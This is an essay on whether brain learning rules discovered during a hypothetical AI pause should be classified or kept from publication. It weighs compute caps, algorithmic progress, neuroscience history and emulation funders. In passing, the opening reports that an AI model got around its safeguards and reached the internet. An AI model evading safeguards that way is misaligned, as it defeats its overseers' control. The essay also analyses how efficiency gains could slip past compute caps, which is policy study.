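# Classifying or restricting the publication of learning algorithms discovered by neuroscience during a pause on AI development

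## Why would a pause on AI raise the question of secrecy in neuroscience?

A pause on AI development is an enforced international halt on building more capable general AI. It would not by itself stop neuroscientists from studying how brains learn, and engineers might be able to use their findings to build the forbidden AI. Governments could respond by classifying such findings, which means making them secret by law and punishing disclosure, or by restricting publication in some milder way. The question is hypothetical, because no government has imposed a pause. The closest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt. The treaty only leaves room to extend its research limits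 to kinds of AI other than today's.

At the end of 2026 the existing pauses are voluntary and short. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). On November 30 Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, though its smaller-scale research continues (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The best-known open letter, a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for a halt. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as voluntary self-policing (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'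 AI development*). The same month Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met again in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of every written statement, and President Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The closest thing to a binding text in the United States is a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

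### Emulation and the learning rule

Whole brain emulation would produce a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave and learn as that brain would. Engineers design and train de novo AI, the kind that companies now sell, without copying any brain. To make an emulation, researchers would have to scan a brain finely enough to obtain its connectome, a map of its neurons (about 86 billion in a human brain) and the connections between them. They would also have to know how neurons respond to their inputs and how the connections change with experience.

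A learning rule, called a plasticity rule in the brain, determines how connections between neurons change. In a textbook example, a connection strengthens whenever the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Nearly all artificial networks learn using backpropagation, which computes how much each weight (the strength of a connection in the network) contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Nobody knows what the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses to correct its errors. A brain model without the brain's learning rule might run plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would form no new memories, so a full emulation requires finding that rule.

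*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons for wanting a whole brain emulation. An emulation might keep the motives of the person it copies, whereas the goals of other advanced AI are uncertain. It may also be easier to understand, because people have long experience of human minds. Researchers would probably emulate simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* well before humans, which would give society some warning. But according to the profile, human motives might not survive in such a strange environment, and humans can be selfish and cruel in familiar ones.

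These hopes depend on a pause because AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls emulation at human scale within our lifetime "a monumental task", and the brain-emulation researcher Max Schons has guessed at the late 2040s for a first human emulation, with a possible delay of decades. Emulation can arrive in time to make AI safer only if AI is held back for a long time, and Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. Other people want brain models to study disease and consciousness, and a halt on AI gives them no reason to stop.

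Neuroscientists' work might still advance AI. 80,000 Hours warns that scanning and simulating brains could yield insights for neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's working principles without copying any individual's brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the stronger argument that a completed emulation would be a great help, but a partly completed project would mostly advance AI.

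### What a better learning rule would do to a compute cap

Proposals for a pause rely heavily on a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of operations that a developer may use to train an AI system. A cap is attractive because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest is in the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, have inspectors approve and monitor anything above 10²², and forbid concentrations of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over their cap. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶,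 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A cap on computation leaves developers free to improve algorithms and data. Algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability, and it has been fast enough that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a cap would not pause development even if it were set below what developers commonly use.

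Estimates of how fast learning algorithms improve differ. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each one's accuracy at predicting text to its size, training data and date. It found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale of capability and estimates a gain of about 6-fold a year. This estimate is shaky. Separating better algorithms from larger training runs requires knowing how much capability extra computation adds when the algorithm stays the same, and the paper had usable data for only three families of Meta's Llama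 models. The results ranged from no gain to 50-fold a year. On the paper's central figures, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and would still rise by about 0.3 if training computation stayed constant, so a perfectly enforced cap on computation would remove somewhat less than half of the increase.

Other estimates are spread around these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 3.22-fold gain a year, based on the falling price of running openly released models at a fixed score, after allowing for better hardware. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model so far to reach each level of capability. It therefore measures how quickly followers match capabilities that others have already reached.

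We can use the yearly rate to convert a single discovery into years of ordinary progress. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and a discovery improves it by a factor G at once, the discovery is worth ln G / ln g years. The best reference case is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it brought a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Nobody has measured the gain that a learning rule from the cortex would bring, so tenfold is a round guess, slightly above the median estimate for the transformer.

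| Ordinary yearly gain | The transformer's 7.2-fold gain is worth | A 10-fold learning rule would be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60-fold | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2-fold (AI research mostly halted) | 10.8 years | 12.6 years |

The rate in the last row is invented, and it matters most here. A pause that also limited AI research would, if it worked, slow ordinary progress almost to zero. The better it worked, the more a single result from outside AI research would stand out, because little else would be making the cap less effective. One neuroscience paper could then weaken the cap as much as a decade of the machine learning research that the pause had restricted.

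Measured in operations, the effect does not depend on the yearly rate. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce what previously took 10²⁵, so governments would have to cut the limit to 10²³ and the monitoring threshold to 10²¹ to restore the original protection. Small clusters are the harder problem. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow without monitoring, need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations if each sustains 10¹⁵ a second. With the better algorithm, they would match the old result in about ten weeks, and in two years they could do the equivalent of ten times the limit without being inspected. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes where this trend would end, with a single consumer graphics card being enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on computation no longer workable.

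Scher and colleagues worry less about the steady trend than about jumps of this sort. Regulators could plan for a steady 3-fold gain each year by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but a jump on the scale of the transformer might give them little warning.

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that an algorithm gives the same gain at every scale, which looks doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for the decade to 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small models, used the literature for the rest, and could explain less than 100-fold at small scale. The remainder seems to come from a few innovations that help more as training grows. In their experiments the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, an older design,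 to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, and they extrapolate to about 77 times at 2017 training scales. (The 2024 model, by contrast, has the transformer's advantage nearly constant, at 6.6-fold for 10²² operations and 7.2-fold for 10²⁵.) If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on computation would work better than the table suggests, because it would keep everyone at the scale where past discoveries helped least. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which capabilities stagnate once computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

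That work also gives the main reason for doubt. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because computation kept growing and they searched at large scale. Under a cap, they would search at smaller scales. Companies already show an interest in doing more at small scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need for the same capability, and that they use their private methods mainly to fit more capability into smaller, cheaper models, which is what someone evading a cap would want.

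A cortical learning rule could fall on either side of this divide. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads, which suggests a method that would work well with modest resources. But some of that advantage may come from wiring that evolved beforehand, which a learning rule alone would not reproduce. The tenfold figure is a plausible bad case for the designers of a cap to consider, but the past decade gives no strong reason to expect it at the scale a cap allows.

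### Four ways to control a finding

People who want to "restrict" a dangerous result may mean any of four policies. Suppose a laboratory recording from the cortex of mice is close to working out a learning rule.

A ban on the research would end the experiment, so nobody could leak the learning rule or use it in an emulation. Scher and colleagues propose such a ban for AI itself. Their draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to find violations. They think this is feasible partly because few people have the relevant skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands.

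Classification would let the laboratory finish its work, because the state would make the rule secret but allow cleared scientists to keep using it for emulation. This would suit a government that wants both emulation and a pause. It works only if officials recognise the rule's significance before its discoverers talk about it, and only until an uncleared group finds the same rule independently. It is hard to say how long that would take. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that part of the industry's efficiency gain is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people assume, which suggests that secrecy can delay independent discovery for some time.

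Prepublication review happens later than classification and is usually less restrictive. An outside body reads the manuscript and may ask the scientists to leave out details or hold the paper back. Review can be voluntary or compulsory. The learning algorithm itself is not a legal secret, and members of the laboratory may have presented it at a conference before the review begins.

The laboratory could publish its paper in full and keep the recordings and the connectome in an archive open only to approved users. This would not protect a learning rule stated in the paper, because readers could use the rule without the data. Restricting the data is useful earlier, before anyone has found the rule, because an outsider with the recordings might discover it through an analysis the laboratory has not thought of.

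## Has neuroscience given machine learning usable algorithms?

Restricting neuroscience makes sense only if findings about the brain lead to better AI. This has happened at least once on a large scale, when recordings from the visual cortex led to the convolutional networks that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. In other well-known examples, engineers and neuroscientists arrived at the same idea separately, or the idea went from computer science to neuroscience. No learning rule found in the brain has replaced backpropagation in a leading AI system. But the future may be different, because neuroscientists have only recently been able to test how the cortex corrects its errors, and funders have now committed more than a billion dollars to this research.

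### The historical record

Artificial neural networks began as a simplification of biology. In *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) trace the early networks' use of many simple, neuron-like processing units and all-or-none signals to the brain. Today's networks keep the units but pass graded numbers between them.

The clearest later transfer from neuroscience to machine learning took three decades. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed bars and edges to anaesthetised cats and recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others, which they named complex cells, responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. In 1962 they proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells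 that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this wiring plan into an image recogniser, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer checked every position in the image for the same small pattern, the next layer responded if the pattern had appeared anywhere nearby, and further pairs of layers did the same with larger patterns. The neocognitron could therefore recognise a character that had shifted or changed shape a little. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used a network with similar repeated pattern detectors to read handwritten digits from US mail. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network, running on graphics processors, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom in deep learning.

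Repeating a detector across the image saves a great deal of computation. A layer that connects every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every unit in a grid of the same size has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights to learn, while a 5 × 5 detector reused at every position has 25. But the visual cortex supplied only the wiring plan, not the learning rule. Fukushima used a simple competitive rule, in which the units that responded most strongly to an image strengthened their connections to it, and LeCun replaced it with backpropagation. An official reading Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper probably could not have guessed what engineers would do with it in 1980, let alone in 2012.

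Experience replay is a weaker case. Long-Ji Lin introduced it to machine learning in 1992 as a way to learn more from experience that is hard to gather. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat explored beforehand. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in *Nature* in 2015, stores its recent experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive frames of a game are so alike that training on them in order is unstable. DeepMind's researchers cited the hippocampus as an inspiration, so neuroscience may have encouraged them to return to a method that machine learning already had.

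With temporal-difference learning, neuroscience was the recipient. A program that uses this method learns to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions. If V(s) is the reward it predicts from situation s, and it then receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The program then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ. Richard Sutton gave the method its general form in 1988, building on computer science and on psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz was recording from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light instead,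 and if the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dipped at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that δ behaves in the same way. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and their collaborators repeated the pattern, finding signs in mouse dopamine neurons of a method that predicts the whole range of possible rewards, which machine learning had adopted about three years earlier.

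The transformer owes little to biology. Its central operation, attention, came from machine translation, where researchers wanted a program to look back at the relevant words of the original sentence as it wrote each word of the translation. The Google team that designed the transformer in 2017 dropped the older method of processing words one at a time so that chips could handle them all at once. In 2021 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a version of the transformer closely resembles a model of the hippocampus, but language models had already been using transformers for years.

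Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient procedure in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. The idea of a neural network came from biology. But Francis Crick had objected by 1989 that real neurons could hardly work this way, and Farisco and colleagues still consider exact backpropagation in the brain unlikely. They also caution against expecting much from copying the brain, because some of its features may be workarounds for the limits of living cells. For instance, neurons may communicate in brief spikes because cell membranes carry signals worse than copper does.

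Five cases are too few to reliably estimate how often neuroscience produces algorithms that engineers can use. But neuroscientists publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and only a handful in the past seventy years have traceably affected how engineers build AI. Most findings could not affect how well a compute cap works. The ones that might are about credit assignment, the problem of working out which connections to change during learning.

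### The credit-assignment problem

When a network with many layers makes a mistake, some of its connections contributed to the mistake and others did not. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how each connection should change. Backpropagation solves it by passing the error backwards from the output. A neuron i that feeds several neurons j in the next layer receives the error share

δᵢ = f′ᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ,

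where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from i to j, and f′ᵢ measures how much the output of i changes when its input changes. The connection from an earlier neuron k to i then changes by −η δᵢ xₖ, where xₖ is the activity of k and η sets the size of the step.

A living neuron would have trouble using this formula. The neuron would need to know the strengths of its outgoing connections, but those are properties of synapses (the junctions between neurons) on other cells, and synapses mostly carry signals in one direction. Artificial networks also compute the errors in a separate backward pass, whereas the brain has to keep perceiving and acting while it learns.

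A simpler scheme broadcasts one signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a success, and strengthens whatever connections were recently active. This is a slow way for a large network to learn, because every neuron gets the same signal whether or not it helped. Mark Harnett, the MIT neuroscientist whose laboratory ran one of the experiments below, calls it inefficient for this reason in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. Neuroscientists therefore want to know whether the cortex sends each neuron its own signal, which they call a vectorized signal.

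If the cortex uses a rough approximation of backpropagation, discovering this would not matter to AI, because engineers already have the better version. A dangerous discovery would be a different rule that learns more from the same amount of computation.

### Experiments in the cortex

Experimenters have concentrated on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These neurons receive input through two sets of branches, called dendrites. The basal dendrites surround the cell body and mostly receive signals from the senses, while the apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the brain and receive more feedback from other areas. Theorists have long suspected that this separation lets a neuron keep its teaching signals apart from the signals it is processing.

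The two sets of dendrites, apical and basal, follow different learning rules. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the mice learned a movement. Apical synapses strengthened when they were active together with their neighbours on the dendrite, while basal synapses strengthened when they were active at the same moment as the neuron fired. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected. The textbook rule, which requires the receiving neuron to fire, therefore seems to apply to only part of each cell.

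The discovery shows which synapses change. This had been a mystery, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, even though researchers knew many of the molecular processes involved. The discovery does not explain how a synapse's neighbours come to be active when strengthening it would help the animal, and an engineer would need to know that to build a learning algorithm. Technology Networks' *Neurons use multiple plasticity rules for learning behavior* suggests that giving each unit of an artificial network several rules might improve AI, but this is a hope for future work, and the experiment included no comparison with backpropagation. Supporters of emulation have also taken an interest. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) records a journal club on the paper, held alongside a challenge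 to decode a memory from a static map of synaptic connections.

The best evidence for teaching signals specific to individual neurons comes from Harnett's laboratory. Experimenters normally cannot tell what a neuron's teaching signal should be, because nobody knows how that neuron contributes to a behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. In each mouse, they chose two groups of four or five neurons, intermingled in the same small patch of cortex. The difference between the groups' average activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse received a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Activity in one group, P+, turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other, P−, turned it away. Six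 mice learned the task, mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons.

Francioni and colleagues recorded neurons' apical dendrites and a point close to each cell body. For each neuron, they fitted a straight line relating the sizes of the two signals and measured how far the dendrite's signal rose above or fell below it. In all six mice, signals in P+ dendrites became relatively stronger and signals in P− dendrites relatively weaker as the error shrank, and the pattern reversed when the error grew. A broadcast teaching signal should instead push the dendrites of both groups in the same direction whenever the error shrinks. When the researchers used light to switch on a type of inhibitory neuron that acts on apical dendrites, the difference between the two groups disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally.

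*Nature* published the final version of the study in February 2026, but the findings are some way from an algorithm. The signals are faint. A decoder using only the dendrites' deviations could tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones before the outcome just 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The light also made the neurons less active overall, so the failure to learn may have had causes beyond the loss of a teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only influence what the neuron does at that moment, and they do not know where the signals originate. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The experiment did not include a learning algorithm to compare with backpropagation. Vincent Tang, one of the researchers, told the McGovern Institute that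 he hopes machine-learning researchers will propose models for his laboratory to test.

Scheib, Newman and colleagues published a related experiment, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, in *eLife* in September 2026. A signal that appears during a mistake might teach the neuron, or it might only be part of the command to correct the movement. Scheib and colleagues trained mice to change a skilled movement in response to a cue. Only some errors led to a corrective action, so the researchers could separate the two kinds of signal. They too found that the outermost apical dendrites carry different information from the cell body, this time in the frontal cortex.

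### Testing brain-like rules on a computer

Theorists had built learning rules around apical dendrites well before these experiments. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) described a network whose units received feedback in a separate dendritic compartment. Each unit learned from the difference between its dendrite's activity before and after a teaching signal. The paper also raised the possibility that inhibitory neurons acting on apical dendrites control learning in the cortex, which fits what Francioni and colleagues found when they activated such neurons.

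*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a more recent model that does not need to compare two moments. Each unit's dendrite receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from neighbouring units, and the difference between them is the error signal. If the inhibition correctly predicts what the higher layer sends, the two cancel and the connections stay as they are. This rule, which the paper names dendritic target propagation, adjusted the right connections in several layers of a network without a separate backward pass. The model is meant to explain how the brain might learn, and its networks are tiny compared with a language model.

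In larger tests, biologically motivated learning rules have not outperformed backpropagation. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Adam Santoro and colleagues compared several of these rules with backpropagation on image datasets of increasing difficulty. The rules came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits but fell far behind it on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photograph. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed the gap on ImageNet with a network whose feedback connections gradually learned to mirror its forward ones. This made the rule more like backpropagation, so the approach could at best be expected to match it.

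Prospective configuration is more relevant to a pause because its inventors claim an advantage over backpropagation. Yuhang Song, Beren Millidge and colleagues described it in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. Backpropagation changes the connections first, which then changes the network's activity. Prospective configuration first lets the activity settle into the pattern it should have after learning, then changes the connections to make that pattern permanent.

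Song and colleagues explain the benefit using a bear at a river. Seeing the river makes the bear expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon. One day, because of an ear injury, it smells the salmon but can't hear the water. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

In an example network with three connections, the sight of the river, with value 1, drives a hidden neuron through connection w, and the hidden neuron drives a sound output through u and a smell output through v. All three connections have strength 1, so the network predicts 1 for both outputs, but today the correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers u and w equally, because both contributed to the wrong sound prediction, and leaves v unchanged. The smell prediction is w × v, so it falls along with w. If the step is large enough to bring the sound prediction down to 0.37,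 the smell prediction drops to 0.61, although it was already correct.

Prospective configuration holds the outputs at 0 and 1 and lets the hidden neuron settle at the value h that minimises the total mismatch, (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)². The minimum is at h = 2/3. Each connection then changes by its remaining mismatch multiplied by the activity feeding into it. So w falls by 1/3, u falls by 4/9, and v rises by 2/9, which partly makes up for the fall in w. The sound prediction is again 0.37, but the smell prediction is 0.81, so the network has learned the same amount about the sound with half as much damage to its smell prediction.

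In simulations, Song and colleagues found that their rule beat backpropagation in conditions that animals face, such as learning from few examples, learning from one example at a time, or adapting when the task changes. It also reproduced results from learning experiments with people and rats. The networks were small, however, and the rule needs extra computation, which matters under a compute cap, because the settling has to be simulated step by step for each example. If the settling takes 100 steps, and each step uses about as many operations as an ordinary pass through the network, the rule saves operations only if it needs less than roughly a hundredth of the examples that backpropagation does. Special hardware in which the settling happens physically could remove the need to simulate it, and a cap that counts digital operations might then not cover the training at all.

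### What MICrONS gave machine learning

In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the most direct attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms of the cortex. The programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), had a budget of roughly $100 million. IARPA wanted to use the algorithms to improve machine learning.

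Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine showed video clips to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into some 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. A group at Princeton used machine learning to trace the cells through the images. The dataset, which the teams described in a set of *Nature* papers in April 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses, and anyone can download it.

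The gains for machine learning have been modest. In 2019 members of the Baylor group and their collaborators trained an image classifier while penalising it for representing images differently from the mouse's visual cortex. It kept its accuracy on ordinary images and did considerably better than standard networks on noisy ones, but engineers did not adopt the method widely. The best-known AI model to come from the programme predicts how a mouse's neurons will respond to new videos, so in that case machine learning has helped neuroscience. Researchers are still looking for new algorithms. The Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* describes a young researcher's work on a new approach to learning in computational models, illustrated with neurons from the MICrONS dataset.

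MICrONS was poorly suited to finding a learning rule because it mapped the cortex of one mouse at one moment. Researchers can look for traces of the rule in the finished wiring, but they would learn more from several maps made at different stages of learning, or from experiments like Wright's that follow the same synapses for days. The project's disappointing results are therefore weak evidence about what a project aimed at plasticity would find. MICrONS does show that an intelligence agency can fund this kind of research with the stated purpose of improving AI and still release the results. The data have been public for years, so it is too late to restrict them.

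### Flourish and Astera Neuro

Private funders are now making a similar bet with more money. Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which cites a *Wired* report. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. The company is building its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex and that some researchers regard as its basic processing units. According to Chowdhry's *Flourish*, the company aims to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build a system that approaches the brain's abilities on less than 50 watts. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough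 in about five years, or within ten at most.

Flourish wants to turn maps of neural wiring into software that would run on existing processors, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. It does not plan to make chips. Such software would trouble the designers of a compute cap, because it can be copied in seconds, while a new chip takes years to manufacture and can be traced. However, the company's stated goal is to save energy, and a cap limits operations. A model could save energy by moving less data while performing just as many operations. Flourish's interest in models that need less training data is more relevant, because a model that learns as much from a tenth of the data would normally need about a tenth of the operations.

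There is little evidence so far that Flourish will succeed. It had not shown a working model, a benchmark result or a product when The Next Web wrote about it during the fundraising. Reardon has since said that the company has built models that learn continuously, and it is developing a memory system inspired by the hippocampus, but these are its own claims. Chowdhry reports that some experts doubt that a single core algorithm exists. The valuation is also weak evidence about the science, because one of the main investors, Lux Capital, has ties to Reardon. It employs him as a venture partner, as Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes, and it backed his previous company, which Meta bought.

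The Astera Institute, a nonprofit whose co-founder Jed McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency, has a broader programme. Astera (2025) announced that it would spend more than $600 million over ten years on Astera Neuro, led by Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for working out how neurons in the monkey brain represent faces. Tsao's central hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic elements according to rules, much as a language combines words. Her group wants to test this by recording from large numbers of neurons and then writing patterns of activity back into the brain to create particular experiences. One aim is to find principles for AI systems that are "orders of magnitude more efficient" than current ones.

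Astera also has an AI division, which it expects to work closely with Tsao's. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI over the coming decade and lists credit assignment with rare rewards among the problems to solve. George, who came from Google DeepMind, had earlier built a brain-inspired vision system that needed few examples to break text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. Astera's *Neuro-AI* presents the brain as living proof that a more efficient path to intelligence exists. The brain does show that cells can produce intelligence on about 20 watts, but that efficiency may depend on properties of cells that software on ordinary chips cannot reproduce.

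The two organisations would pose different problems for a government that wanted secrecy. Flourish has a commercial reason to keep an algorithm to itself, at least until it sells something. Astera promises on its programme page, *Neuro*, to share its results, data, code and methods as it produces them. It has also decided to publish only outside traditional journals, so prepublication review that relied on journal editors would miss its papers.

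### Could machines find the rule without the brain?

Secrecy in neuroscience would achieve little if AI researchers could find the same rule by searching for it. In 2020 Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google gave a search program, AutoML-Zero, only basic mathematical operations and simple image-classification tasks. The program started from empty algorithms, changed them at random, and kept the ones that classified best. It eventually produced small two-layer networks that learned by backpropagation, although no neural networks had been built into it. The tasks were very small, but the result shows that a search can rediscover a learning rule by selecting algorithms for performance.

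In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* a more powerful search for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their system ran many learning agents on 57 Atari games at once. A second network took each agent's experience as input and produced the targets towards which the agent adjusted its predictions and its choice of actions. The system then altered this second network to increase the reward the agents collected. People usually decide what such an agent should predict, for example the total future reward, but here the search could give the predictions any meaning that helped. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on the Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search.

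The search used roughly a thousand of Google's third-generation TPU cores for less than three days, or about 10²² operations at the chips' peak speed. That is a hundredth of the cap in the MIRI draft and about the level at which inspectors would begin to monitor a training run. Regulators could not rely on computation limits alone to prevent such searches. A ban on AI research would cover them, but regulators could enforce it only if someone noticed the search.

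Oh and colleagues changed only what their agents learned to predict. The agents still used backpropagation to adjust their connections, so the search did not look for a new solution to credit assignment. AutoML-Zero did look for one, but only on toy problems. A search has to test a very large number of candidate rules, so it works best when short trials that use little compute can show which rules are better. If a cortical rule is better only over months of continuous learning, or only in a network with the right wiring, each trial would take a lot of compute and the search could easily miss the rule. Experiments on the brain would then be hard to replace, and a government that kept their results secret could expect to gain more time.

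## Would emulation research reveal usable algorithms before it produced an emulation?

Emulation research would probably reveal usable algorithms first if the researchers wanted an emulation that could learn. They would have to work out how the cortex changes its connections, and an AI developer could try out the answer long before anyone had a working emulation. A project that only mapped wiring would reveal much less. People who worry about AI have argued for about fifteen years over which would come first, and two of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes, debated it in some detail in 2026.

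### Earlier hopes and doubts

Around 2010 Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, described emulation as a platform for building safe AI. Emulated researchers could be copied many times and run much faster than biological people, so they could do a great deal of careful thinking about AI in a few years. Supporters also saw emulation as close to all-or-nothing, because a copy that worked at all would probably keep the person's motives, whereas designers of AI built from scratch could always give up some safety for speed.

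The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more doubtful in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, because engineers could use its findings about the brain without completing an emulation. He considered neuromorphic AI possibly the least safe kind, since its builders would imitate the brain without fully understanding it and without preserving anyone's motives. He added that emulations would presumably go on to build AI from scratch, so humanity would face two successive dangerous transitions. He thought pursuing emulation first would be attractive only if one were quite pessimistic about biological humans managing AI themselves.

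Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain's algorithms to make AI safer, says the traditional view in his field is that achieving emulation before brain-like AI is "desirable but unrealistic". *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) explains that researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build brain-like AI, and somebody would probably do that first. A more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, questions whether that order is even desirable. It rates emulations as no more obviously trustworthy than AI and unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. It finds them valuable mostly in one narrow scenario, where a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature.

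### The argument from partial emulations

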